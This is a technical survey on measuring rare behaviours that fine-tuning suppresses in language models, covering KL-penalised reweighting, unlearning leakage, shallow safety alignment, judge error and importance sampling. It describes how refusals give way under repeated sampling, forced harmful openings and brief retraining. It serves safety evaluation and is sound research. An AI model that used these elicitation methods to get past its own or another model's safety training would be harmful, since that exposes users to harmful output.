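# Estimating and eliciting rare behaviours that fine-tuning has suppressed in language models

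## Why fine-tuning makes behaviours rare without removing them

A large language model gets most of its abilities from pretraining, in which developers train it to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. The result is a *base model*, which will continue almost any kind of text, including abusive and dangerous text. Developers therefore fine-tune it, training it further on much less data to follow instructions, refuse certain requests and drop certain habits. The *target model* is the fine-tuned model whose rare behaviour someone wants to measure. Its base model is the version from before the fine-tuning that suppressed the behaviour.

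Fine-tuning often makes a behaviour very unlikely without reducing its probability to zero. A test of a few thousand responses can't distinguish the two, but a deployed model may answer enough queries for the behaviour to appear. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that answers a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of harm, and so produces one harmful output a day on average. A *tail probability* is the probability of an event too rare to show up reliably in ordinary testing. Estimating one, or collecting examples of the behaviour behind it, requires knowing what fine-tuning leaves in place.

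### A model as a distribution over responses

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a prompt and the tokens written so far, it computes a number called a *logit* for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits $v_i$ into probabilities:

$$P(\text{token } i) = \frac{\exp(v_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(v_j/T)}$$

Here $T$ is the *temperature*, which whoever runs the model can set. If there are only two possible tokens, with logits of 2 and 0, their probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12 at a temperature of 1, and 0.98 and 0.02 at a temperature of 0.5. As $T$ approaches zero, the probability of the more likely token approaches 1. In the limit, called *greedy decoding*, the model always picks the most likely token, so each prompt has one fixed response. Many systems also use top-p sampling, which keeps the most likely tokens up to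 a total probability of $p$ and discards the rest.

A *rollout* is one complete response or episode sampled from a model. Its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the prompt and the tokens before it. Nobody can list the whole distribution, because the possible responses outnumber the atoms in the observable universe (Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn, 2024, *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*). But anyone with access to the logits can compute the probability of a given response exactly, and drawing samples doesn't require that access.

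Multiplying many token probabilities gives unwieldy numbers, so researchers add their logarithms instead. A 100-token answer whose every token has probability 0.8 has a *log-probability* of −22.3 nats (units of the natural logarithm), which is a probability of about 2 in 10 billion. Any particular long answer is therefore improbable, even an ordinary one. Researchers instead want the probability of an *event*, the set of all rollouts that count as showing the behaviour. A *judge*, which may be a classifier, another model or a person, decides which rollouts count. The *query risk* is the event's probability under the target model for one fixed prompt.

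A softmax computes each token's probability from an exponential, which is never zero. At any temperature above zero, and without a top-p cut-off, every possible rollout therefore keeps some probability (leaving aside rounding in the computer). In this strict sense fine-tuning never removes a behaviour, so the useful questions are how small its probability has become and why.

The last definition is *KL divergence*, which measures in nats how far one distribution $P$ is from another, $Q$:

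$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x)\,\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q)$ averages, over samples from $P$, how much more log-probability $P$ gives each sample than $Q$ does. It is zero only when the two distributions agree, and swapping $P$ and $Q$ generally changes its value.

### Why a penalised reward reweights

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a reward model to predict which of two responses people prefer, then train the language model to score well on it. Pushed without restraint, this ends badly. The best strategy is to produce only the highest-scoring response, over and over. A common recipe therefore subtracts a penalty for drifting from the base model $\pi_0$, and maximises

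$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

where $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The solution takes a few lines of calculus, which *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) sets out. Differentiate with respect to the probability $\pi(y)$ of one response, with a multiplier $\lambda$ to keep the probabilities summing to one, and set the result to zero: $r(y) - \beta(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} + 1) + \lambda = 0$. Rearranging gives

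$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\,\exp\!\big(r(y)/\beta\big)$$

with $Z$ a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. The base distribution is still there, multiplied response by response.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret fine-tuning with a KL penalty as Bayesian inference in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. The base model is the prior, the exponentiated reward is the evidence, and the ideal fine-tuned model is the posterior, so finite evidence never reduces a positive probability to zero. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) likewise proves that anything with positive probability under the reference model has positive probability at the optimum. Removing a behaviour entirely would need a different rule, such as a filter Korbak and colleagues describe that multiplies the probability of every response containing a curse word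 by zero and keeps the others in proportion.

Suppose the base model shows a behaviour in 20% of its responses to some prompt, the reward model scores those responses 10 points below the rest, and $\beta$ is 1. The odds of the behaviour start at 1 to 4, and training divides them by $e^{10}$, about 22,000. The behaviour then appears in about 1.1 of every 100,000 responses. A test of 1,000 rollouts has a 99% chance of containing no cases, while a million uses of the same prompt would produce about eleven. The rate is very sensitive to $\beta$. It would be 1.7 in 1,000 if $\beta$ were 2, and about 5 in 10 billion if $\beta$ were 0.5.

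On the reward scale in this example, the optimum scores only about 0.00001 points higher than deleting the behaviour completely. Leaving the behaviour at 1 in 10,000, nearly nine times the optimal rate, lowers the score by about 0.0001. No real training run resolves differences that small, so the objective hardly controls how much of the behaviour remains. Errors in the reward can also make the behaviour more common. If the reward model wrongly gives full marks to one in a thousand of the unwanted responses, those responses keep their original weight, and the behaviour's probability rises to about 2.6 in 10,000, some 23 times the textbook figure. Most of the remaining cases would then be ones that the reward model failed to recognise.

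### Where training departs from the formula

The formula describes an optimum that training may not reach. Korbak and colleagues note that the network may be unable to represent the ideal distribution, and that reward models are imperfect proxies that a language model can learn to exploit. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) distinguishes two parts of the gap between a trained model and the desired distribution. One part comes from limited data, limited capacity and imperfect optimisation, and the other comes from the objective itself and would remain with unlimited data.

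Training sometimes makes rare behaviours rarer than the formula predicts. The penalty is averaged over the trained model's own samples, so it penalises the model for writing what the base model would not. *ARMOR* (2026) stresses that it only weakly penalises the model for abandoning valid regions of the base distribution. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that this can lead to collapse. When $\beta$ is small and the network cannot represent the optimum, training tends to concentrate on a few acceptable outputs, and harmless variety disappears along with the unwanted behaviour. If developers drop the penalty altogether, the formula no longer applies, because the optimum then gives zero probability to every response except the top-scoring ones.

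Short training errs in the other direction and leaves more of the base model's behaviour in place. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) observed that explicit penalties often make little difference compared with stopping training once the model has drifted a set distance. So the formula is good for explaining why a behaviour survives, but the behaviour's frequency has to be measured because the formula predicts it poorly.

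### Facts that models were trained to forget

Some of the clearest evidence that suppressed behaviours survive fine-tuning comes from *unlearning*, in which researchers train a model to forget particular facts while keeping its other abilities. Each fact has a known right answer, so it is easy to tell when the model still reveals it. For years most tests used greedy decoding, which produces only one of the model's possible outputs for each prompt.

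Scholten and colleagues sampled responses instead of relying on greedy decoding. They tested a Llama 2 model (an open model from Meta) that other researchers had trained to forget the Harry Potter books. The forgetting appeared complete under greedy decoding, but sampling still produced correct answers. For 38% of the questions, the upper confidence bound on the leak probability exceeded 10%. This means the samples could not rule out a leak rate above 10% for those questions, though the actual rates may be lower. They also drew 1,024 responses to one question from TOFU, a benchmark of invented author biographies, and found that unlearning methods with identical greedy scores had clearly different output distributions. Angell and colleagues see the same pattern in safety-tuned models, where repeated sampling brings out harmful answers that greedy decoding misses.

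*Leak@k* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) measures this as a function of the number of samples, $k$. Its metric is the expected score of the most revealing answer among the $k$ samples, which on TOFU amounts to the probability that at least one answer reveals the fact. The results below are for a small Llama model at temperature 1 with no top-p cut-off. NPO, BLUR-NPO and RULE are unlearning methods.

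| Model | Leakage, 1 sample | Leakage, 128 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Original, trained on the facts | 0.288 | 0.886 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.745 |
| Retrained without the facts | 0.169 | 0.622 |
| BLUR-NPO | 0.109 | 0.552 |
| RULE | 0.001 | 0.041 |

In the middle row, a model that never saw these biographies still produces the right answer within 128 tries 62% of the time. *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) reports the same surprising result and suggests that the model can guess well because the biographies it did see resemble the missing ones. A correct answer alone is therefore weak evidence that a model has kept the knowledge. The relevant measure is how much more often it succeeds than the model that never saw the biographies. By that measure, NPO retains about 31% of the original model's advantage at one sample and 47% at 128, so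 the surviving knowledge is easier to detect with more samples.

RULE repeatedly adds the model's own leaked answers to the training set and retrains. The resulting model gives the right answer far less often than the never-trained model. A model that had only forgotten the answer would still guess it sometimes, so one that gets it right less often than guessing would has learned to avoid it. A developer may want that result, but it is poor evidence of forgetting.

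The probability of a rare behaviour depends on the sampling settings as well as the model. With top-p at 0.2, leakage on TOFU barely grew with more samples, even at temperature 1, because the cut-off removed the tokens that would have started a leak.

### Safety training and the first few tokens

Refusal training suppresses harmful answers mainly by changing the first few tokens of a response. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared safety-tuned models with their base models, token by token, along harmful answers. The KL divergence was high over the first few tokens and much lower afterwards. The base version of Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of 330 harmful instructions, but when the researchers forced its answers to open with a stock refusal phrase, the rate fell to between 2% and 16%, depending on the phrase.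 When a safety-tuned model's answer started with part of a harmful response, its rate of harmful completions rose from near zero to over 50%.

The reweighting formula accounts for part of this. Written token by token, it multiplies the base probability of each next token by a factor that reflects how much that token improves the expected reward. Once the reward is settled, later tokens can't change it, so the optimal model matches the base model from there on. *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?* (Young, 2026) proves a matching result for the training process. The training signal at each position equals the covariance between the choice of token and the expected harm of the finished response, so it is zero once the harm is decided.

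A response that opens helpfully can still switch to a refusal. Suppose the base model would do so 1% of the time. With a reward gap of 10 and $\beta$ of 1, the true optimum would switch in 99.5% of cases, far more often than Qi and colleagues observed. Their own explanation seems better here: training scores responses that the model itself writes, and a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never writes any other opening, so it is almost never trained to recover from one. Young's averages are also taken over the model's own output, so they give those openings little weight. Training therefore departs most from the formula on the rare responses that tail estimation is meant to measure. For a shallowly trained model, the query risk is roughly the probability of a non-refusing opening times the base model's chance of continuing from it without refusing.

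Developers have since tried to make safety training take effect deeper into responses. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports suppressing unsafe text 2.7 times more strongly than a standard method at token positions 20 to 100. *SAVeR²* (2026) trains models to reason about safety and finds that their divergence from the base model stays high throughout responses to safety prompts. However, researchers still usually describe current models' safety alignment as shallow, as in *ShallowDefend* (2026).

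Deep alignment does not guarantee that a behaviour is removed either. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) trained small models on safety reasoning written by stronger models. The remaining unsafe responses diverged less from the base model, on average, than the safe ones did, which suggests that they came from the base model's distribution. For many of the prompts that had produced an unsafe response, more than half of eight fresh samples were safe. The difference in divergence was noisy and the models had at most 14 billion parameters, so these results are only suggestive about much larger models.

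### Telling suppression from removal

By contrast, a model may lack a capability because its developers filtered the relevant material out of the pretraining data. The base probability is then low because the model never learned the capability, and undoing the fine-tuning recovers nothing. The retrained TOFU model approximates this case on a small scale. Its developers withheld the facts at a later stage of training, but the facts are about fictitious authors, so the model could not have learned them elsewhere.

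A tail probability alone cannot show whether a model lacks a piece of information or has learned to withhold it. A model that never saw a particular eight-digit catalogue number would guess each digit with probability 1 in 10, and the whole number with probability 1 in 100 million. A model that knows the number but has learned to withhold it could have the same overall probability, but with a very unlikely first digit and nearly certain later ones. The token-by-token log-probabilities would therefore differ between the two models. Reisizadeh and colleagues saw the second pattern in *Leak@k*, where the model's confidence in the remaining tokens rose sharply once sampling happened to produce the first sensitive one.

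A model can also retain knowledge that none of its outputs reveal. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Do LLMs Really Forget?* that the last layer of a network, which turns internal states into logits, can stop responding to a direction in those states that still encodes the information. The outputs then leak nothing, although the knowledge is intact. To test for this, they trained small decoders on the internal states of unlearned models and scored them on questions held out from that training. When asked for the year of a party mentioned in a news article, one model answered 2004, but a decoder reading an earlier layer recovered the correct year, 2005. They also retrained unlearned models for 75 steps on a small part of the forgotten material. Knowledge of the forgotten set returned markedly in models unlearned with the standard methods.

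Both tests, like sampling, need a control model that was never trained on the material being tested, because a decoder can guess and a model can learn something new in 75 steps. Where such a control exists, fast relearning of facts outside the retraining sample is strong evidence of suppression. Nobody can afford to train the control for a frontier model, and the cheapest substitute is to measure how often the base model shows the behaviour. If the base model shows it often and the target model rarely does, fine-tuning suppressed it.

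### What a rare output can be

A rare output may be harmless. For example, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, study how often a small model trained on children's stories writes something very hard to read, which hurts nobody. If fine-tuning has suppressed legitimate variety, more of these harmless outputs might be welcome.

For unwanted behaviours such as abusive replies or confident fabrications, frequency is most of what matters, because the expected harm grows with the number of occurrences.

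If a model correctly answers a question it supposedly cannot answer, it may have a latent capability, and the frequency of such answers in ordinary use can badly understate the concern. Even one success in 100,000, if it is unlikely to be a guess, may mean that the model has knowledge that anyone able to retrain it could bring out. The same rollout can fall under two of these headings, as when a model that normally refuses gives accurate dangerous instructions. A judge built to detect policy violations may be unable to tell whether those instructions would work.

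## Defining the event and sampling plainly first

Before drawing any samples, a tester must decide what varies from one trial to the next, how the model samples tokens, and which rollouts count as showing the behaviour. Two careful testers who make these choices differently can report rates a hundred times apart for the same model.

### What varies between trials

To measure query risk, a tester fixes the prompt and lets only the response vary. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) set up the problem this way in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) instead draw prompts at random and decode greedily, so the choice of prompt is the only source of randomness. In a deployed system, both the prompt and the response to a given prompt usually vary, and the probability that a random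 use shows the behaviour is the query risk averaged over the prompts that users send.

Suppose the average rate is 1 in 100,000. Every prompt might have the same small chance of producing the behaviour, or one prompt in 100,000 might produce it every time while the rest never do. If the risk is spread evenly, greedy decoding will almost certainly miss the behaviour, while a million responses to any one prompt will contain about ten instances of it. If the risk is concentrated in a few prompts, greedy decoding over enough prompts will reveal the full rate, but sampling a million responses to an ordinary prompt will produce no instances.

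Anyone estimating the average also has to be careful about counting trials. If $Q$ is the query risk of a randomly drawn prompt, then $n$ prompts with $m$ responses each give an estimate with variance

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(Q)}{n} + \frac{\mathbb{E}[Q(1-Q)]}{nm}$$

Extra responses to the same prompts shrink only the second term. If each prompt either always or never produces the behaviour, that term is zero, so a thousand responses to each of 100 prompts give an estimate no more precise than one response to each. For a fixed number of responses, using a new prompt for each one gives the most precise average, provided the prompts represent real use.

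### Decoding settings can make the answer zero

Top-k sampling keeps a fixed number of the most likely tokens and, like top-p sampling, discards the rest. The discarded tokens needn't be very unlikely. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (Hewitt et al., 2022) gives the example of the prompt "My name", after which GPT-2 assigns "is" a probability of 0.96. With top-p at 0.95, "is" becomes the only possible continuation, so "was" can never appear.

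Top-p sampling can greatly change the measured risk of behaviours that depend on the first few tokens. Suppose a model gives 97% of its first-token probability to one token that opens a refusal, and half of the answers that open any other way are harmful. The query risk is then 1.5%, assuming the model never abandons a refusal once it has started. With top-p at 0.95, only the refusal token can be sampled, so the query risk is zero and drawing more samples would not reveal the 1.5%.

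Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *The Truncation Blind Spot*, ran human-written text through five open models to measure how much ordinary language these cut-offs exclude. They found that top-p at 0.9 excluded about 8% of the tokens. They also warn that a software library's default settings can add a cut-off that the tester never asked for. If a report gives only the temperature, readers therefore can't be sure whether a cut-off was also applied.

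Temperature also matters because it can change a small probability a lot. Lowering it from 1 to 0.7 turns odds of 1 to 1,000 between two tokens into about 1 to 19,000. Nazeri and colleagues ran one model on one prompt at both temperatures and found no harmful responses at 0.7 and four at 1.0. This difference is in the expected direction, but if the two runs were the same size and the true rates were equal, all four harmful responses would still occur at 1.0 by chance one time in sixteen.

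A tester should copy the deployed settings to forecast what users will see. Temperature 1 with no cut-off is better for learning what fine-tuning has left in the model, because it samples the model's own distribution. Outside testers can't always choose these settings. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), requests to Claude Haiku 5.5 that set the temperature, top-p or top-k can return an error.

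### Where the judge draws the line

A judge that answers yes or no defines the event directly, but many judges give a graded score, which requires choosing a threshold. Angell and colleagues used the judge from StrongREJECT, a benchmark of harmful requests. The judge scores each response at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and they counted 0.75 and above as harmful. When they studied invented facts, they used a different judge and two thresholds. A response had to score at least 50 out of 100 for both hallucination and coherence, so gibberish did not count.

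The event also depends on how much of a rollout the judge considers. Nazeri and colleagues treat a response as harmful if any opening part of it is harmful, whatever follows. An answer that gives dangerous instructions and then withdraws them counts as harmful under that rule, but a judge grading the complete response might not count it. For models that reason before answering, the tester must also decide whether the judge reads the reasoning as well as the answer.

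Graded scores carry more information than a yes or no, and several later methods use them to guide a search, but they don't make a rare event easier to bound. Scholten and colleagues give a bound for graded scores that covers every threshold at once. With confidence $1-\alpha$, the probability of scoring above any chosen level is at most the observed share above it plus $\sqrt{\ln(1/\alpha)/2n}$, where $n$ is the number of responses. For 10,000 responses and 95% confidence, the added term is 0.012, so the bound is 1.2% even if no response exceeds the threshold. That is about 40 times the bound from a yes/no count. Testers who care about one threshold should therefore fix it before looking at the scores and count the responses that exceed it.

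### False positives can outnumber the real hits

Let $p$ be the true probability of the event. A judge's *sensitivity*, $s$, is the share of true events that it flags, and its *false-positive rate*, $f$, is the share of all other rollouts that it flags. The share it flags overall is, on average,

$$q = s\,p + f\,(1-p)$$

If a behaviour occurs in 1 in 100,000 rollouts, and a judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, then a million rollouts will contain about 10 true events, of which the judge will flag about 9. It will also flag about 1,000 of the other rollouts. A tester who trusts the judge will report a rate of about 1 in 1,000, which is a hundred times too high, even though the judge is right about 99.9% of the rollouts. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that an imperfect judge inflates low rates and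 deflates high ones. This judge would inflate any true rate below about 1%, which includes any rate low enough to be called a tail probability.

Lee and colleagues recommend a standard correction, which solves the equation above for $p$:

$$\hat p = \frac{\hat q - f}{s - f}$$

Here $\hat q$ is the share of rollouts that the judge flagged. The correction works well for common events but badly for rare ones. In the example, the tester expects 1,009 flags, but chance moves that number up or down by about 32, far more than the 9 flags that come from real events. Nearly 40% of the time there would be fewer than 1,000 flags, so the formula would give a negative probability. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of AI peer reviewers that uses the same correction, sets such results to zero.

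All this assumes the tester knows the false-positive rate exactly. In practice, the tester estimates it from a sample of human-labelled responses, and Lee and colleagues include the uncertainty from that sample in their error formula. Their formula implies that keeping this one source of error to 10% of the true rate would take about 1.2 billion labelled harmless responses. *ScopeBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents stay within the boundaries set for them, uses the corrected rate only as a check on how much judge error might matter. It reports the violations that a program can verify as a lower bound, with the uncorrected rate beside it.

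Re-checking the hits is a much better remedy. A person who reads all 1,009 flagged rollouts can discard the false hits and keep the 9 real ones, which gives an estimate of 0.9 in 100,000. The reader must apply the same definition of the event as the judge, and should read every flagged rollout, because a random hundred would contain fewer than one real hit on average. Re-checking does not recover the event that the judge missed. Dividing by the judge's sensitivity would correct for missed events on average, but testers measure sensitivity on known examples, which may be easier to recognise than the ones the model produces once in 100,000 tries. Finding the missed event directly would mean reading almost a million unflagged rollouts.

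Adding more automated judges is a poor substitute for human labelling. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four judges with human labels on responses to adversarial prompts and found that the judges performed close to random guessing. The StrongREJECT judge had already flagged all of these responses, so they were unusually hard cases, and the result is weak evidence of how well judges recognise a plain refusal. But a second judge would have to sort flagged responses like these. The judges also made the same mistakes on some types of request, where they agreed almost unanimously but were still often wrong.

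Human re-checks suggest that false positives are common even when the behaviour isn't especially rare. Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, had people grade 400 responses that the StrongREJECT judge had flagged. The flag was correct for 59% of greedy answers, and for 54% of answers that were the only one flagged among many samples. Correcting for this would roughly halve an estimate, which is tolerable for a tail probability. But these percentages don't apply to rarer events, because as the behaviour becomes rarer, the same judge flags fewer true cases and almost as many false ones.

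### What a count of hits can show

Plain sampling means drawing $n$ independent rollouts from the target model and counting the hits, $X$. With a perfect judge, $X$ has mean $np$ and variance $np(1-p)$. The estimate $X/n$ therefore has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, and dividing by $p$ gives the relative standard error:

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{np}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{np}}$$

The precision depends on the number of rollouts only through $np$, the expected number of hits. A relative standard error of 10% requires 100 hits, which means 10 million rollouts if the true rate is 1 in 100,000. About two-thirds of such estimates would fall within 10% of the true rate, and getting 95% of them that close would require about 38 million rollouts. Anthropic charges $40 per million output tokens for Claude Fable 5.2, so 10 million answers of 300 tokens would cost $120,000 for a single prompt, excluding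 the cost of a judge.

Most tests for rare behaviour end with no hits at all. The estimate is then zero, and as Wu and Hilton point out, it can't distinguish a probability of $10^{-10}$ from one of $10^{-20}$. It does still give an upper bound. If the true probability is $p$, the chance of seeing no hits in $n$ rollouts is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 0.05 and solving gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

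because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. After no hits in 10,000 rollouts, the 95% upper bound is 3 in 10,000. A model that answers a million such queries a day could show the behaviour up to 300 times a day and still be consistent with that clean test. The 95% describes the method: if the true rate were above the bound, a test of this size would have produced at least one hit at least 95% of the time.

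When there are hits, the same reasoning gives both a lower and an upper limit, which form the *Clopper–Pearson interval*. For $x$ hits, the lower limit is the probability at which $x$ or more hits would occur only 2.5% of the time, and the upper limit is the probability at which $x$ or fewer would. For rare events, the limits on the expected number of hits depend almost entirely on $x$, so one table works for any large test. Dividing those limits by the number of rollouts gives the limits on the probability.

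| Hits observed | 95% range for the expected number of hits | Upper limit divided by lower limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 3.7 | no finite ratio |
| 1 | 0.025 to 5.6 | 220 |
| 10 | 4.8 to 18.4 | 3.8 |
| 100 | 81 to 122 | 1.5 |

The first row gives 3.7 where the rule of three gives 3, because a two-sided interval leaves only 2.5% for each tail. After a single hit, the upper limit is still about 200 times the lower limit, so an estimate of "one in 10,000" based on one hit is very imprecise. Nazeri and colleagues object that the lower limit stays at zero until there is a hit, and offer a certified lower bound as an alternative.

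### When to stop sampling

These formulas assume that the tester chose the number of rollouts in advance. Nazeri and colleagues show that the limits jump whenever a hit occurs. Between hits the upper limit falls gradually, so a tester who stops when it looks low enough will tend to stop just before a jump.

Starting a new run after every hit is worse. If the true rate is 3 in 10,000, a run of 10,000 rollouts has a 5% chance of producing no hits. A tester who keeps starting over has a better than even chance of getting such a run within 14 attempts, and applying the rule of three to that run alone would be badly misleading. A team can do this without being dishonest if it finds a hit, changes something irrelevant and tests again.

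Stopping at the first hit tends to overestimate the rate. If the true rate is $p$ and the first hit comes at rollout $N$, the estimate $1/N$ averages about $p\ln(1/p)$. For a true rate of 1 in 100,000, that is about 11.5 times the true rate, because an occasional early hit gives an enormous estimate. A tester can instead decide beforehand to continue until the $r$th hit, with $r$ at least 2, and report $(r-1)/(N-1)$, where $N$ is now the total number of rollouts. This estimate is correct on average. *A Coin Flip for Safety* also recommends collecting several flagged responses for each request, because the first may be a false positive.

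### Ten thousand answers to the same request

Angell and colleagues applied plain sampling on a large scale. They gave five safety-tuned models 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, without adding text meant to defeat the safety training. For each request they collected one greedy answer and 10,000 answers at temperature 1. The table shows the share of requests that produced at least one answer the judge classified as harmful.

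| Model | One greedy answer | 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The 74.0% for Llama-3.1-8B is a share of requests, so harmful answers could still be very rare among the samples. A request with a query risk of 1 in 10,000 has a 63% chance of producing at least one hit in 10,000 tries. A greedy refusal does not show that harmful answers are rare either, since a model that refuses in 70% of its samples may well refuse under greedy decoding too. Query risks have to be estimated from the number of hits on each request.

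False positives probably explain some of the requests with only one or two hits, but they can't be as common as in the worked example above. A judge that flagged 1 in 1,000 harmless answers would flag about ten in every 10,000, so almost every request would have at least one hit. For Olmo-3-7B, 82% of requests had none. The judge must therefore wrongly flag far fewer than 1 in 1,000 of this model's typical refusals, and its false positives are likely to be concentrated on requests where the model gives borderline answers.

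How the models compared also changed with the number of samples. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B tied under greedy decoding, but after 1,000 samples per request, Llama-3.1-8B had given harmful answers to more of the requests. A ranking based on single answers may therefore fail to predict which model is more harmful in heavy use. Reisizadeh and colleagues, however, found that unlearning methods almost always kept the same order as the number of samples grew, and that this order matched the one under greedy decoding.

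For anyone making such comparisons, Reisizadeh and colleagues also supply a better estimate of the chance of at least one hit in $k$ samples. Given $n$ responses of which $c$ are hits, it is

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}$$

which is the share of all possible sets of $k$ responses that contain a hit. With 3 hits in 10,000, the estimated chance of seeing at least one in 1,000 samples is 27%. Using all the responses makes the estimate less noisy than drawing a single batch of 1,000 would, but the formula works only for $k$ up to $n$. It can't forecast a deployment larger than the test.

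The same limit applies to the requests that produced only clean answers. Each has a 95% upper bound of 3 in 10,000, and lowering that bound to 1 in a million by plain sampling would take 3 million clean answers per request. Angell and colleagues designed their estimator to reach such low probabilities with far fewer answers by sampling from a model that misbehaves more often.

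## Importance sampling from a model that misbehaves more often

When a tester samples directly from the target model, nearly all the rollouts fail to show the behaviour. In *importance sampling*, the tester instead samples from a different model, the *proposal*, which shows the behaviour often, and then corrects for the difference between the two models.

### Reweighting each hit

Let $P(x)$ be the probability that the target model produces rollout $x$, $Q(x)$ the probability that the proposal does, and $S$ the event. The tail probability $p$ is a sum over the rollouts in $S$, and multiplying and dividing each term by $Q(x)$ leaves it unchanged:

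$$p = \sum_{x\in S} P(x) = \sum_{x\in S} Q(x)\,\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

The right-hand side is an average over the proposal's rollouts, in which a rollout outside the event counts as zero and a rollout inside it counts as $w(x) = P(x)/Q(x)$, its *importance weight*. So a tester can draw $n$ rollouts from the proposal, have the judge pick out the hits, add up their weights and divide by $n$:

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\,:\,x_i\in S} w(x_i)$$

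If the target gives a certain harmful answer once in 100,000 rollouts and the proposal gives it half the time, each hit has a weight of 1/50,000. A thousand samples from the proposal contain about 500 hits, whose weights add up to 0.01, and dividing by 1,000 gives the correct rate of 1 in 100,000.

This estimator is *unbiased*, meaning that its average over endless repetitions is exactly $p$, as long as the proposal can produce every event rollout the target can. A top-p cut-off on the proposal can break this condition, so testers should sample the proposal without one. $P(x)$ must still include whatever temperature and cut-off the tester chose for the target.

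The weights correct for the change of model but not for the judge's mistakes, and false positives can distort the estimate more than in plain sampling. Suppose the target nearly always gives the same refusal and the proposal gives it half the time, so that the refusal has a weight of about 2. If the judge wrongly flags it once in 1,000 samples, the estimate rises by 0.002, which is 200 times the true rate in the example above. It therefore makes sense to re-check hits by hand starting with those that have the largest weights.

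### The ideal proposal

The variance of the estimate depends on how closely the proposal follows the target within the event:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat p) = \frac{1}{n}\left(\sum_{x\in S}\frac{P(x)^2}{Q(x)} - p^2\right)$$

An event rollout that is much more likely under the target than under the proposal adds a very large term to the sum. The variance is zero when $Q(x)$ equals $P(x)/p$ inside the event and $0$ outside it. This proposal is the target conditioned on the event, written $P_S$ below. Every sample from it lies in the event and has weight $p$, so one sample would give the answer. We can't use it directly because its probabilities depend on the unknown $p$.

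The ideal does show what a practical proposal should aim for. It should produce the event often, and it should produce the different forms of the event in the same proportions as the target. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, separate the two requirements by writing the squared relative standard error as

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\hat p)}{p^2} = \frac{1}{n}\left[\frac{1-h}{h} + \frac{\chi^2}{h}\right], \qquad \chi^2 = \sum_{x\in S}\frac{P_S(x)^2}{Q_S(x)} - 1$$

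where $h$ is the proposal's hit rate and $Q_S$ is the proposal conditioned on the event. The $\chi^2$ term is zero when the proportions match. With matching proportions and a hit rate of one half, 1,000 samples give a relative standard error of about 3%. If the event has two forms that are equally likely under the target, but 99% of the proposal's hits take the same form, $\chi^2$ is about 24 and the relative standard error rises to 22%. For an event with a probability of 1 in 100,000, plain sampling would still need about 2 million rollouts to do as well.

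### How many samples are enough

A practical rule for the sample size comes from Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*. For a rare event, they prove that the estimate becomes accurate at roughly

$$n \approx \exp\!\big(D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_S \,\|\, Q)\big)$$

samples, and that far fewer are not enough. The KL divergence averages $\log(P_S(x)/Q(x))$ over event rollouts drawn from the target, so it is large when the proposal neglects rollouts through which the target usually reaches the event.

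Plain sampling is a useful check on the rule. Its proposal is the target itself, so $P_S(x)/P(x)$ equals $1/p$ for every rollout that contains the event. The divergence is therefore $\log(1/p)$, and the rule gives $1/p$ samples, which produce one hit on average. A relative standard error of 10% takes 100 hits, so the rule gives only the scale at which estimates begin to work.

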